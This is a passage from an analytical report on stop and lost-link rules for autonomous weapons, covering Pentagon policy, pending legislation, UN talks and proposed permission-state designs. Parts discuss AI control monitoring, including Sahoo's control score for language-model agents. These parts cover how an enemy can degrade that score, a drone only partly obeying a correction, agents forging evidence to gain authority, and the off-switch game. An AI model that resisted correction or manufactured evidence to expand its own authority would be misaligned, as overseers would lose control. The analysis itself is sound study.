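An operator can partly avoid this problem by selecting a group instead of a single vehicle. The directive permits "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a target, but not a model of tank in general. An operator who has seen a column in a satellite picture could send a semi-autonomous munition after it, even beyond radio range. But at 10 metres a second, the column could be six kilometres away after ten minutes, and the munition would have to find it again without attacking similar tanks or a farmer's bulldozer on the way.

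### Supervised weapons far from their supervisors

The directive is strictest about weapons it calls operator-supervised. Their designers must enable operators to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. The glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. Read literally, the directive therefore requires that operators be able to stop the weapon even while the enemy is jamming.

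A ship's crew can usually meet that requirement because they control their gun by cable. The directive exempts such weapons from senior review when they defend people against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one, provided the weapons target objects and not people. The exemption covers the familiar uses of Phalanx and Patriot, although the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed that a supervisor can fail to prevent even a single wrong launch.

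A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, whose operators may be hundreds of kilometres away. Suppose an enemy jams an uncrewed ship's satellite link and then fires a missile at it. The missile probably hits if the ship's gun is fail-stop. A fail-continue gun can defend the ship, but nobody can intervene if it fires at a fishing boat. The Pentagon might argue that a well-protected radio is enough, since the definition concerns what designers intended to provide. The text doesn't specify how much jamming the radio has to withstand.

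### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon must be shown to work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" before it is used. A test in which the radio always works would not satisfy this requirement. The directive's glossary lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

The directive does not treat every halt as safe. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A drone that turned back whenever it met interference would attack few bystanders, but it would be a poor weapon by this standard. The directive gives no number for an acceptable level and leaves the thresholds to a senior official.

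Showing that errors are rare takes many flights. If a drone attacks the wrong target on one flight in 100, the chance that it makes no such mistake in 300 flights is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A test team would need about 300 flawless flights to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 100. At ten flights a day, that takes a month. At the pace Swope describes in Ukraine, the enemy could have changed its jamming several times before the tests ended. Simulations are quicker, but they can include only the kinds of jamming that somebody has anticipated.

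The directive partly addresses this. Before senior officials approve a new autonomous weapon for use, its developers must show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. But if the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered, the modified weapon may need a new review before development and another before use. These reviews could delay an urgent change, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive them in cases of urgent military need.

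Other clauses address forged stop commands by requiring cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that interference could cause. Operators must also have clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions", but the clause does not require those procedures to work during jamming.

### The promise to "disengage or deactivate"

The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's AI principles of February 2020. One of them, called "governable", requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

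The principle is narrower than a general right to abort because it covers only unintended behaviour, such as a munition circling over the wrong village. If the munition attacks the intended vehicle just as a bus pulls up, it is behaving as designed, and the principle's wording doesn't clearly cover the need to stop it because of the bus.

The principle also doesn't specify whether a human or software must do the stopping. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon, proposed wording that mentioned "human or automated" disengagement, but the final version dropped the words "human or automated". Software that detects a fault and ends the mission could therefore satisfy the principle without a communications link. However, it may be unable to detect a fault in its own detection code.

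The United States promoted similar wording internationally through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023. Under the first version, states should build in the ability to disengage or deactivate systems. The November version softened this to suitable safeguards, such as the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, and listed disengaging or deactivating the system as an example of a response. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but not Russia or China. It is not binding, and a state could endorse it and still deploy drones that carry on when jammed.

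### An order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to object. He quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and its interest in adapting commercial or open-source AI. He worried that a rushed revision would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment, and that American or allied troops and civilians would die as a result.

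Gallego also argued that autonomous weapons could threaten American forces' access to the foreign bases they depend on. If a weapon killed people in a host country, that country's government might close a base or refuse overflights. An enemy could therefore gain by manipulating a hastily built weapon into causing such an accident. On this view, a weapon that is too hard to stop is also a military vulnerability, because an enemy can use it to divide the United States from its allies.

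Gallego gave no example of an enemy doing this, and he asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility. The nearest case may be the Ukrainian drone that strayed into Latvia in May, possibly because of jamming, but nobody has shown that Russia intended it to go there. Still, the danger doesn't depend on a proven case, because an enemy that already jams a drone only has to notice where it goes.

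The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest version the public can read. An unpublished revision could still exist. In April the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the change became public only when Bloomberg reported it, in an article NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

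### The Senate's "intervention or termination"

Congress may put some of the directive into law, which would make those parts harder for a defence secretary to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved an annual defence bill with a section on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the weapons would have to allow human supervision, include methods for "intervention or termination", and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control.

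"Intervention or termination" is the association's summary, and a court or a designer would need the exact wording. If termination can be automatic, a timer might be enough, and a munition could continue without a link until its time ran out. If a person must always be able to intervene, a munition would have to stop if its link were jammed. The requirement for manual control supports the second reading, because nobody can take manual control without a working link.

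The committee drew heavily on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which calls for "continuous and rigorous human oversight" and for personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons (U.S. Senate, 2026). If the final law contained those words and the Pentagon took them literally, the Pentagon could hardly use a weapon that flies beyond contact. The committee also took parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). That bill defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words as the directive, so it does not treat losing the ability to intervene as a separate category.

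The committee would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. These records would help investigators after a strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia, but a munition that explodes may destroy its own records, and a jammed one can't transmit them first. The bill would also require DOT&E to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies. The association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

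The bill had not become law by early December. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes it needed. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 eight days later. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House bill orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, which is not the same as writing a stop into law.

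Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise in November, and they had probably not finished by 3 December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes a memo of that date about a new command for autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon still wanted legislation for the command. Both bills expire if Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027. The clause could return soon afterwards, because the Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

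### Does required control help the enemy?

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in April 2026 that the United States can require human control and still keep its weapons effective. Ukraine's fibre-optic drones offer some support for this, as do drones that steer themselves to a target their pilot has marked. But these examples come mostly from within about 20 kilometres of the front, so they are weaker evidence about weapons searching for targets far behind it.

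The targeting doctrine of April 2026 makes the opposing argument. It warns that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also predicts a move from people starting each action to AI starting actions while people monitor it. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy could be out of date within six months and had to account for what adversaries were doing.

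The need for speed is a good reason to replace human approval with human monitoring, but the risk of jamming isn't, because monitoring also needs a communications link. The directive already allows for fast defence, and for autonomous weapons that keep operating without contact if senior officials approve them, so it doesn't give an enemy a general way to stop American weapons. A law requiring continuous monitoring would let an enemy stop weapons that depend on a radio link by jamming it.

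The remaining complaint is that the reviews and tests take time, and an enemy with fewer rules may field new weapons sooner. Judging that complaint would require knowing how long the reviews take and how many dangerous faults they find. Neither Gallego's letter nor Bloomberg's account of the doctrine includes those figures.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 update, is less worried than Gallego about a revision. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first, though he would like Congress to enshrine the human role in decisions to use force. His trust seems reasonable for faults that would kill the weapon's own users, but commanders have less immediate reason to notice a fault that harms civilians far from any friendly unit.

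Human control can also fail without jamming. In the early days of the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it as a military facility. If the Pentagon is right that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions, someone presumably approved the strike. Requiring approval could have prevented it only if the person approving had better information.

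### Weapons that nobody can terminate

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

In 2022 China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon would be lethal, act without human control for its entire task, and be impossible to terminate. It would also kill regardless of the circumstances and target, and learn on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. On the usual reading, the ban would cover only weapons with all five features.

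Very few weapons would fall under China's proposed ban. The drones near Bakhmut, as Kokhanovskyy describes them, had the first three features it requires, but they looked for particular kinds of target, and nothing suggests that they learned during the flight. The ban would therefore not cover them. They would not count as acceptable weapons either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The proposal leaves a large gap between the two categories, which includes drones that carry on through jamming.

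The 2025 versions of the negotiators' own draft, known as the "rolling text", instead called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. They also mentioned self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. As in the American directive, people could set most of these limits before launch.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has gone further, asking states since 2021 to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. These restrictions would include effective human supervision, with people able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. If jamming cut a radio-controlled weapon's link to its operator, the weapon could meet that standard only by stopping.

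### Two more years in Geneva

The treaty's members held a five-day review conference in November 2026. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

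The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement". The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one. The ICRC noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The compromise moves the process forward but does not require anyone to build a stop into a weapon.

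If the experts propose such a duty, states will find it hard to check whether others comply. An inspector can see whether a drone has an antenna, but its response to a lost link may be a single setting in a menu, as on DeltaQuad's drone. A state could show inspectors a fail-stop weapon and switch it to fail-continue before a war. It could then jam freely, stopping the weapons of an opponent that had kept the rule while its own kept flying.

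Limits on duration are easier to check when they depend on hardware. A munition that carries 30 minutes of battery power and flies at 25 metres a second can travel 45 kilometres at most. Changing its software cannot keep it circling over a town for nine hours, although its owner could fit a larger battery if the airframe had room.

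## Weapons that lose permissions in steps instead of halting

Some researchers want a weapon under interference to lose its riskiest permissions first and keep the others. Fail-stop and fail-continue only determine whether a weapon pursues or abandons an attack. But a loitering munition also navigates, searches, tracks vehicles and reports what it finds, and most of these actions are much less dangerous than an attack when the radio link fails.

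Burak Oktenli made the most direct proposal of this kind in August 2026, in the Modern War Institute article where he replies to the sanctuary objection. He defines a weapon's permission state as the actions its software may carry out without new human input. Commanders and operators keep the legal authority, but an enemy with a jammer can change the permission state, so Oktenli treats it as a target that designers have to defend.

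### Shrinking at once, recovering slowly

In Oktenli's example, a munition is flying inside an area its commander has approved. Its datalink drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys degrade its sensor data. The software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then a clean position fix arrives, or the link comes back for a few seconds. If the software restores permissions as quickly as it withdrew them, the munition may attack because of one brief improvement in a long stretch of bad evidence.

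When evidence hovers around a threshold, a weapon switches back and forth between a larger and a smaller set of permissions, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Suppose a munition may attack only if its software identifies the target as a tank with at least 90 per cent confidence, and four successive readings are 91, 89, 92 and 88 per cent. The munition has permission, loses it, regains it and loses it again, although nothing on the ground has changed.

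Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means setting different thresholds for switching in each direction. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and leave it as it is in between. A munition could lose permission to attack as soon as confidence falls below 90 per cent, and regain it only after confidence has stayed above 95 per cent for 30 seconds.

Oktenli wants recovery to depend on lasting evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new input from the operator, or some combination. The recovery time could vary by weapon, because a gun facing a mass attack can't wait as long as a munition near civilians. Developers would list what must be true before a weapon may take each kind of action, and write separate rules for losing and regaining each permission. Testers would then attack the recovery rules with pulsed interference and plot how the permissions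 change. According to Oktenli, the Pentagon's test manual already calls for trials under electronic attack, but doesn't yet make the permission state over time a standard measurement.

He also wants each restored permission to lapse if the evidence behind it changes before the attack. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes how software could enforce such a rule by numbering each version of an agent's permissions. In one example, a trading program queues an order approved under version 41. New evidence then lowers the trading limit, which creates version 42, and the final checkpoint rejects the order because its version number is out of date. The same check could prevent a munition from diving at a target under a permission it received before the smoke arrived. Shajari tested the method only on simulated trades.

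Oktenli (2026), in *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments*, reports 250 simulated runs of a related design for drones. The simulation ran in a web browser and covered five scenarios, which included false satellite signals, a lost radio link and conflicting sensor readings. The software detected a collapse in sensor reliability in under 0.2 seconds and changed the drone's level of authority in about 0.15 seconds. These times come from a simulated clock, so they don't show how fast a real drone's computer would react. The summary of results also gives no figure for the harder problem of an enemy who times pulses to prevent recovery.

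### A jammer that transmits 3 per cent of the time

Oktenli wants designers to plan a useful minimum of permitted actions before the mission, in answer to the objection that constant jamming would "create sanctuary". A munition barred from attacking might still navigate, track, move to a better position, relay data or fly back. A munition might also be allowed to attack some types of target if readings from several independent onboard sensors agree, while other types would require outside confirmation.

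The value of this minimum depends on what the enemy is jamming. If satellite navigation fails but the radio works, a munition tracking a rocket launcher can send pictures to a crew, who may recognise the place and call in artillery. If the radio fails, the munition has to fly back into contact to send the pictures, like Corbett's reconnaissance drone, and the launcher may leave in the meantime.

Slow recovery lets the enemy protect the launcher with much less jamming. Suppose a munition loses permission to attack after a one-second disturbance and regains it only after 30 seconds of uninterrupted clean evidence. An enemy who transmits for one second in every 30 leaves gaps of only 29 seconds, so the munition never regains permission. If it has 40 minutes of fuel left, the enemy can hold it off until the fuel runs out with 80 seconds of transmission in total.

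The table shows how the recovery time affects two enemies. One fakes clean evidence to make the munition attack too early, and the other sends one-second pulses to keep it from attacking at all.

| Recovery time | How long the first enemy must keep up the fake | Share of the time the second enemy must transmit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 second | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 17% |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 3% |
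| 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.8% |

Oktenli warns about pulsed interference mainly because a weapon that recovers its permissions too quickly might let an enemy choose when the weapon may act. His remedy, slower recovery, helps prevent premature attacks but also makes it easier for an enemy to keep the weapon from attacking at all.

The jammer can still be found, because good equipment can take a bearing on a one-second transmission. But ten jammers could take turns, each transmitting only once every five minutes.

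Designers could also let a disturbance set the recovery clock back partway instead of resetting it to zero. If each disturbed second cancelled five clean ones, a munition facing the same pulses would soon have permission for 24 of every 30 seconds, and the enemy would have to transmit for about a sixth of the time to block permission completely. The drawback is that an enemy faking clean evidence could also succeed despite a few interruptions.

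A better answer is to have an operator restore the permission in the gaps between jamming pulses. Oktenli lists restoration by an operator as one route to recovery. If the radio works for 29 seconds out of every 30, the operator can look at the picture and do this, so the enemy has to jam the link more or less continuously. This doesn't help a munition that has flown beyond radio range.

Recovery rules can also fail by restoring a permission on forged evidence. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), a paper about software agents, similarly accepts that an agent may manufacture the evidence that earns it more authority, and relies on a fixed ceiling that no evidence can raise. For a munition, the ceiling would be the area and target types that its commander set before launch. An enemy who faked 30 seconds of clean evidence could then cause an attack only within those limits, though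 it could still hit the wrong vehicle.

### Sahoo's control score

Subramanyam Sahoo, a fellow at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, published a more elaborate scheme in March 2026. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, is concerned with military AI agents built on language models, which interpret orders in ordinary language and make their own plans. The framework tracks six measures of human control:

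- how closely the agent's interpretation of orders matches what its operators meant
- how much its behaviour changes when an operator corrects it
- how closely its beliefs about the situation match the operator's
- how much remains of its "irreversibility budget", from which each action subtracts up to one point depending on how hard it is to undo
- how recently the agent and its operator confirmed that they agree about what it is doing
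- what share of a group of agents responds to test commands and behaves as ordered.

Each of the six measures runs from 0 to 1, and the lowest is the overall control score. That score determines which of five levels applies.

| Control score | Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Continue, with more frequent checks |
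| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Take only reversible actions |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Protect itself and hold position, with explicit approval for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down |

Sahoo uses the lowest measure because an average can hide a serious failure. If five measures were perfect and the sixth were 0.1, the average would be 0.85 and the mission would continue as normal, even if the sixth showed that the agent ignores corrections. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a similar rule for high-risk AI agents in general. An agent may act only if it passes every applicable check, and a missing result counts as a failure.

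### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. Their score starts at 0.92. At minute 23, an enemy feeds them false sensor data suggesting an important target nearby, and three of the drones accept the data as valid. Their estimates of the situation now differ from the operator's, and the score falls to 0.64. The commander orders more frequent checks and sends the three drones a test command.

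At minute 28 the commander tells all three drones to disregard the false target. One only partly complies, moving 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, which limits the whole group to reversible actions. At minute 33 the commander resets that drone's disputed beliefs, the drone rebuilds them from sources the operator has verified, and the score rises to 0.71. After a scheduled check at minute 45 the score is 0.86, and the drones return to normal operations.

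Sahoo invented this scenario and its numbers to show how the parts would work together, and acknowledges that the six measures still need calibration.

The numbers also don't quite follow the framework's formulas. The irreversibility measure is 0.71 at minute 33, and a spent budget doesn't refill by itself. The score therefore can't reach 0.86 at minute 45 unless the commander has granted more budget, which is allowed under the framework but isn't mentioned in the scenario. Without that, the drones would still be at the "Elevated" level.

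The score at minute 28 has a similar problem. The correction had 0.4 of its intended effect, which Sahoo divides by a target of 0.6 to get 0.67. At the other times for which the scenario gives both figures, the score equals the raw ratio, as if the target were 1. With a target of 1, the score at minute 28 would be 0.40, and the drones would be on the edge of the "Minimal" level. These may be slips in an illustration, but the choice of target would determine how much freedom a real drone had.

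### One low measure is enough

Because the lowest of the six measures is the one that counts, an enemy can exploit the rule by lowering any one of them. Sahoo recognises the danger and calls such an attack "denial-of-governance", because the enemy degrades the measures of control without attacking the drones.

Jamming the radio is probably the easiest method, since it stops the drone and its operator from confirming that they agree. Suppose the measure of their agreement falls steadily to zero over 60 minutes without contact. A drone would then fall below 0.6 after 24 minutes and below 0.2 after 48, even if its other five measures were perfect. The framework also limits a drone to reversible actions as soon as it misses a scheduled check, and the drones in the scenario have one every 15 minutes. This is effectively a lost-link rule with several stages, and an enemy who learns the schedule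 can jam the radio when a check is due.

An enemy could also deliberately lower the group measure. If jamming prevents four of the eight drones from answering a test command, the measure falls to 0.5 and all eight are restricted until the operator removes the silent ones from the group.

An enemy could place decoys to make a drone use up its irreversibility budget. Each drone in the scenario has five points, and a fully irreversible action, such as transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon, uses one. After two such actions the measure is 0.6, and using any more of the budget puts the drone in the "Restricted" level. Even without an enemy, a drone would lose permission for irreversible actions after using little more than 40 per cent of its budget.

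Each added measure also makes an accidental restriction more likely. If each of the six had an independent 2 per cent chance of reading too low during a mission, the chance of at least one accidental restriction would be 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 per cent.

Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret, varying them randomly within approved limits, and including such attacks in tests. Secrecy makes it harder for an enemy to do just enough to hold a measure below a threshold. It does little against an enemy who can cut the link completely and push the measure to zero. Random thresholds would make the drones less predictable to their own crew.

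Oktenli's approach seems better on this point, because a weapon loses only the permissions that depend on the failed evidence. If an attack required a clear camera picture and an accurate position but no radio contact, jamming the radio alone wouldn't prevent it. But his approach needs more rules, and testers have to check them together. Six kinds of evidence that can each be good or bad make 64 combinations, and testers also have to consider how quickly an enemy can switch between them.

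### The case for carrying on

Advocates of weapons that keep working in a degraded state argue that interference will be normal in a major war. In the Atlantic Council report *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to presume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. If so, a force that halts fully whenever a link fails would be halted much of the time. Daniels mentions autonomous systems that keep tracking targets after losing contact with their operator, but he also warns that the technology is ahead of the authorities, testing and training that people need to trust it. The report's funders include Leidos, a defence contractor with an interest in the spread of such systems.

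Civilian engineers already design machines to lose functions gradually. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) want to adapt methods from cars, factories and power systems, including software that monitors a machine and adjusts its behavior as conditions get worse. They stress that these methods still need validation against adversaries. A car's software has to handle rain and a dirty camera, but seldom someone who studies its rules to make it stop. *Software-Defined Defence* sets a target of 2029 to 2030 for validating the full process under realistic operational conditions.

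DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has flown drones that continue their missions without communications. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests in Arizona, with up to six real drones and 24 virtual ones. A human commander gave them objectives. The testers then cut off the drones' communications and satellite navigation for extended periods while they searched for targets behind simulated air defences and carried out simulated attacks. DARPA (2019) reports that in another demonstration, in February 2019, six real drones and up to 14 virtual ones achieved their objectives without communications or GPS.

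These are the agency's own announcements, and they give no rates for failures or attacks on wrong targets. They are good evidence that a group of drones can continue a mission using orders it received earlier, but they don't show whether a weapon can lose permissions at the right moment and regain them safely. No one appears to have published a flight test of that.

### Orders given in advance

A weapon in a degraded state relies on decisions that people made before they lost contact with it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes recording these decisions in an "advance control directive". She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would authorise a weapon's future actions while they had time to think and consult experts, and the directive would make clear who was responsible.

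Devitt expects commanders to prepare by working with the weapon in exercises, trials and simulations. A simulation could slow down a weapon that reacts in milliseconds so people could examine each decision. It could also speed up the uneventful weeks of an underwater vehicle's patrol. She describes the chapter as a method for developing such directives, and it doesn't set specific legal requirements or operational limits.

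The medical comparison is useful because both documents apply when their author can't be asked. But unlike a patient deciding about their own body, a commander makes choices about other people's lives. A hospital also has no enemy who reads the directive and fakes the symptoms that trigger a particular clause. A military directive would have to be secret, or safe even if the enemy knew its contents.

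In his earlier article for the Modern War Institute, Corbett proposes a narrower kind of advance order: giving drones a version of commander's intent. He focuses on "key tasks", the specific things a force must do, because they are the easiest part of a commander's intent to turn into instructions for a machine. Language software could translate the written orders, although he found little research on doing this for military use. A mistranslation would be especially dangerous if the drone acted on it only after losing contact, so the crew would need to check the translation before launch.

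In a December 2020 test, a US Air Force F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs carrying rules of engagement that a planner had loaded. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the bombs detected a GPS jammer, determined under those rules that it wasn't the most important target, and identified two targets with higher priority. But an error in loading the software kept the new target locations from reaching the navigation system, so the bombs struck a fail-safe location.

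The fail-safe location, chosen in advance for this purpose, limited the consequences of the fault. In a war, the two bombs would still have missed the targets they had chosen, and an enemy who interrupted the same internal message would have caused the same result. AFRL tested four bombs in February 2021 and six that May, and AFRL (2021) says the final test met all three of its objectives. It calls the bombs semi-autonomous because they can use only "plays" from an approved list. The laboratory had no plans to field the technology on this type of bomb.

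### Letting people back into the decision

Advance orders can't cover everything, so some designs let a person take over again when contact returns. Devitt mentions the Bluebottle, an uncrewed vessel that patrols the ocean by itself and switches to remote operation when it needs a human to avoid a collision or handle some other problem. This suits a slow vessel, which can usually wait for an operator, but a munition near its target can't wait long.

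In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli suggested a time-limited pause before any high-stakes action. If no authorisation arrived during the pause, the weapon would abort. A mechanism outside the AI system would enforce this, so an enemy who deceived the AI couldn't use it to bypass the restriction. Under jamming, the pause always ends in an abort, whereas his August article on recovery leaves room for some attacks without contact. The two proposals are compatible if only high-stakes attacks need a person's approval, but then commanders have to decide before launch which attacks those are. For example, they might let a munition strike an isolated radar without approval but require approval for a truck beside a clinic.

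People may not use a link even when it works. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp argue that states should build "reentry" pathways into autonomous weapons. They expect people to hesitate to overrule a machine that is usually right, and they want armed forces to encourage intervention when circumstances call for it.

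They also want to hold people responsible for unjustified interventions that make things worse, but excuse those that were reasonable at the time. This is fair in principle, but it may discourage the interventions they want, because an officer who lets the weapon continue can blame the software instead of having to justify overruling it. To counter this, an army would need to examine failures to intervene as closely as interventions.

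An operator who regains contact also has to find out what happened during the interruption. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, calls for real-time diagnostics and transparent decision paths, and warns that commanders who can't audit a system can only observe it. But more detailed reports take longer to arrive. Suppose the link carries 100 kilobits a second and works for 29 seconds between pulses of jamming. A 200-kilobyte picture takes 16 seconds to arrive, which leaves the operator 13 seconds to study it and send an answer. A 50-kilobyte picture takes four seconds and leaves 25, but it may be too coarse to show whether people beside a truck are soldiers.

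## Calculating when a stop is worth its risk

An operator with only a few seconds to look at a picture can still prevent a bad strike. Scharre reports that in April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E steered a camera-guided weapon towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

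An enemy who could forge a stop order could use it to protect a real radar. An army deciding whether to build in a stop therefore has to compare the harm the stop would prevent with the attacks on real targets that an enemy could use it to block.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do what its human wants, but which isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

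Let U be the value to the human of letting the robot act, which may be negative. Switching the robot off is worth 0. If the robot always acts, the average result is E[U], where E means the average over many cases. If it waits for a well-informed human who stops it only when U is negative, the average is E[max(U, 0)], because every negative result becomes a zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever U could turn out either positive or negative.

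"The Off-Switch Game" examines whether a robot would have a reason to disable its off switch, and the same arithmetic can be used to calculate what a stop is worth to an army. Suppose a munition hits the right target in 90 per cent of attacks, which gains 10 points, and the wrong one in 10 per cent, which loses 40. Without a stop, it averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 points per attack. A perfect stop, which prevents only the attacks on wrong targets, raises the average to 9, a gain of 4 points.

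### Adding an enemy

The game has no enemy, so what follows is an illustrative extension of it. Suppose an enemy can halt the weapon with probability q, whether or not the attack would have been a good one. A halted attack is worth 0, so the weapon with a stop now averages (1 − q) × E[max(U, 0)]. The stop is worth having as long as this is more than E[U], which means

q < 1 − E[U] ÷ E[max(U, 0)].

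For the munition above, the limit is 1 − 5/9, or 44 per cent. If the enemy can halt a larger share of attacks than that, the army would do better without a stop. The table shows how the limit changes with the weapon's failure rate.

| Attacks that hit the wrong target | Average without a stop | Average with a perfect stop and no enemy | Highest tolerable rate of false halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 8 | 100% |
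| 10% | 5 | 9 | 44% |
| 5% | 7.5 | 9.5 | 21% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.4% |

The more reliable a weapon is, the fewer false halts are acceptable. A stop on a weapon that seldom fails prevents little harm, but each false halt still prevents an attack on the right target. If more than 20 per cent of attacks hit the wrong target, the army shouldn't launch the weapon without a stop.

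Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a related pattern without an enemy. They distinguish a switch that a human presses for a reason from one that lightning presses at random, and a forged stop is like the lightning. When the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they split its incentive to wait into two terms:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the true value of the action, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is how much value the overrides would lose if they were random. It grows with μ because a random halt loses more value when the action looks better on average.

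The result depends heavily on the points assigned to each outcome. The gain from an attack has to include any harm that a halt would allow. If a ship's gun saves the ship from a missile, that might be worth 100 points instead of 10. The limit then falls to 4 ÷ 90, or 4.4 per cent, even if 10 per cent of targets are wrong. The points lost for a mistake matter just as much. Patriot's eleven known targets in 2003 were nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. If losing an aircraft is as bad as stopping a missile is good, the limit is 2/9, or 22 per cent. If it is four times as bad, the limit is 89 per cent.

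### Choosing a lost-link rule

Jamming counts as a false halt only if the weapon is fail-stop. A fail-continue weapon that loses its link behaves like one built without a stop, so jamming the link alone can't make having a stop worse than not having one, though forged and induced stops still can.

Because a halt is worth 0, fail-continue is better if the attacks the weapon would carry out while the enemy is jamming it have a positive average value, and fail-stop is better if that average is negative. The table assumes a perfect stop whenever the link works.

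| Share of attacks that the enemy jams | Fail-stop | Fail-continue, if 10% of jammed attacks go wrong | Fail-continue, if 25% of jammed attacks go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 25% | 6.75 | 8 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 7 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 5 | −2.5 |

The last column shows how jamming can reverse the answer. A jammer that also disrupts satellite navigation might raise the failure rate from 10 to 25 per cent, and the average jammed attack then loses 2.5 points instead of gaining 5.

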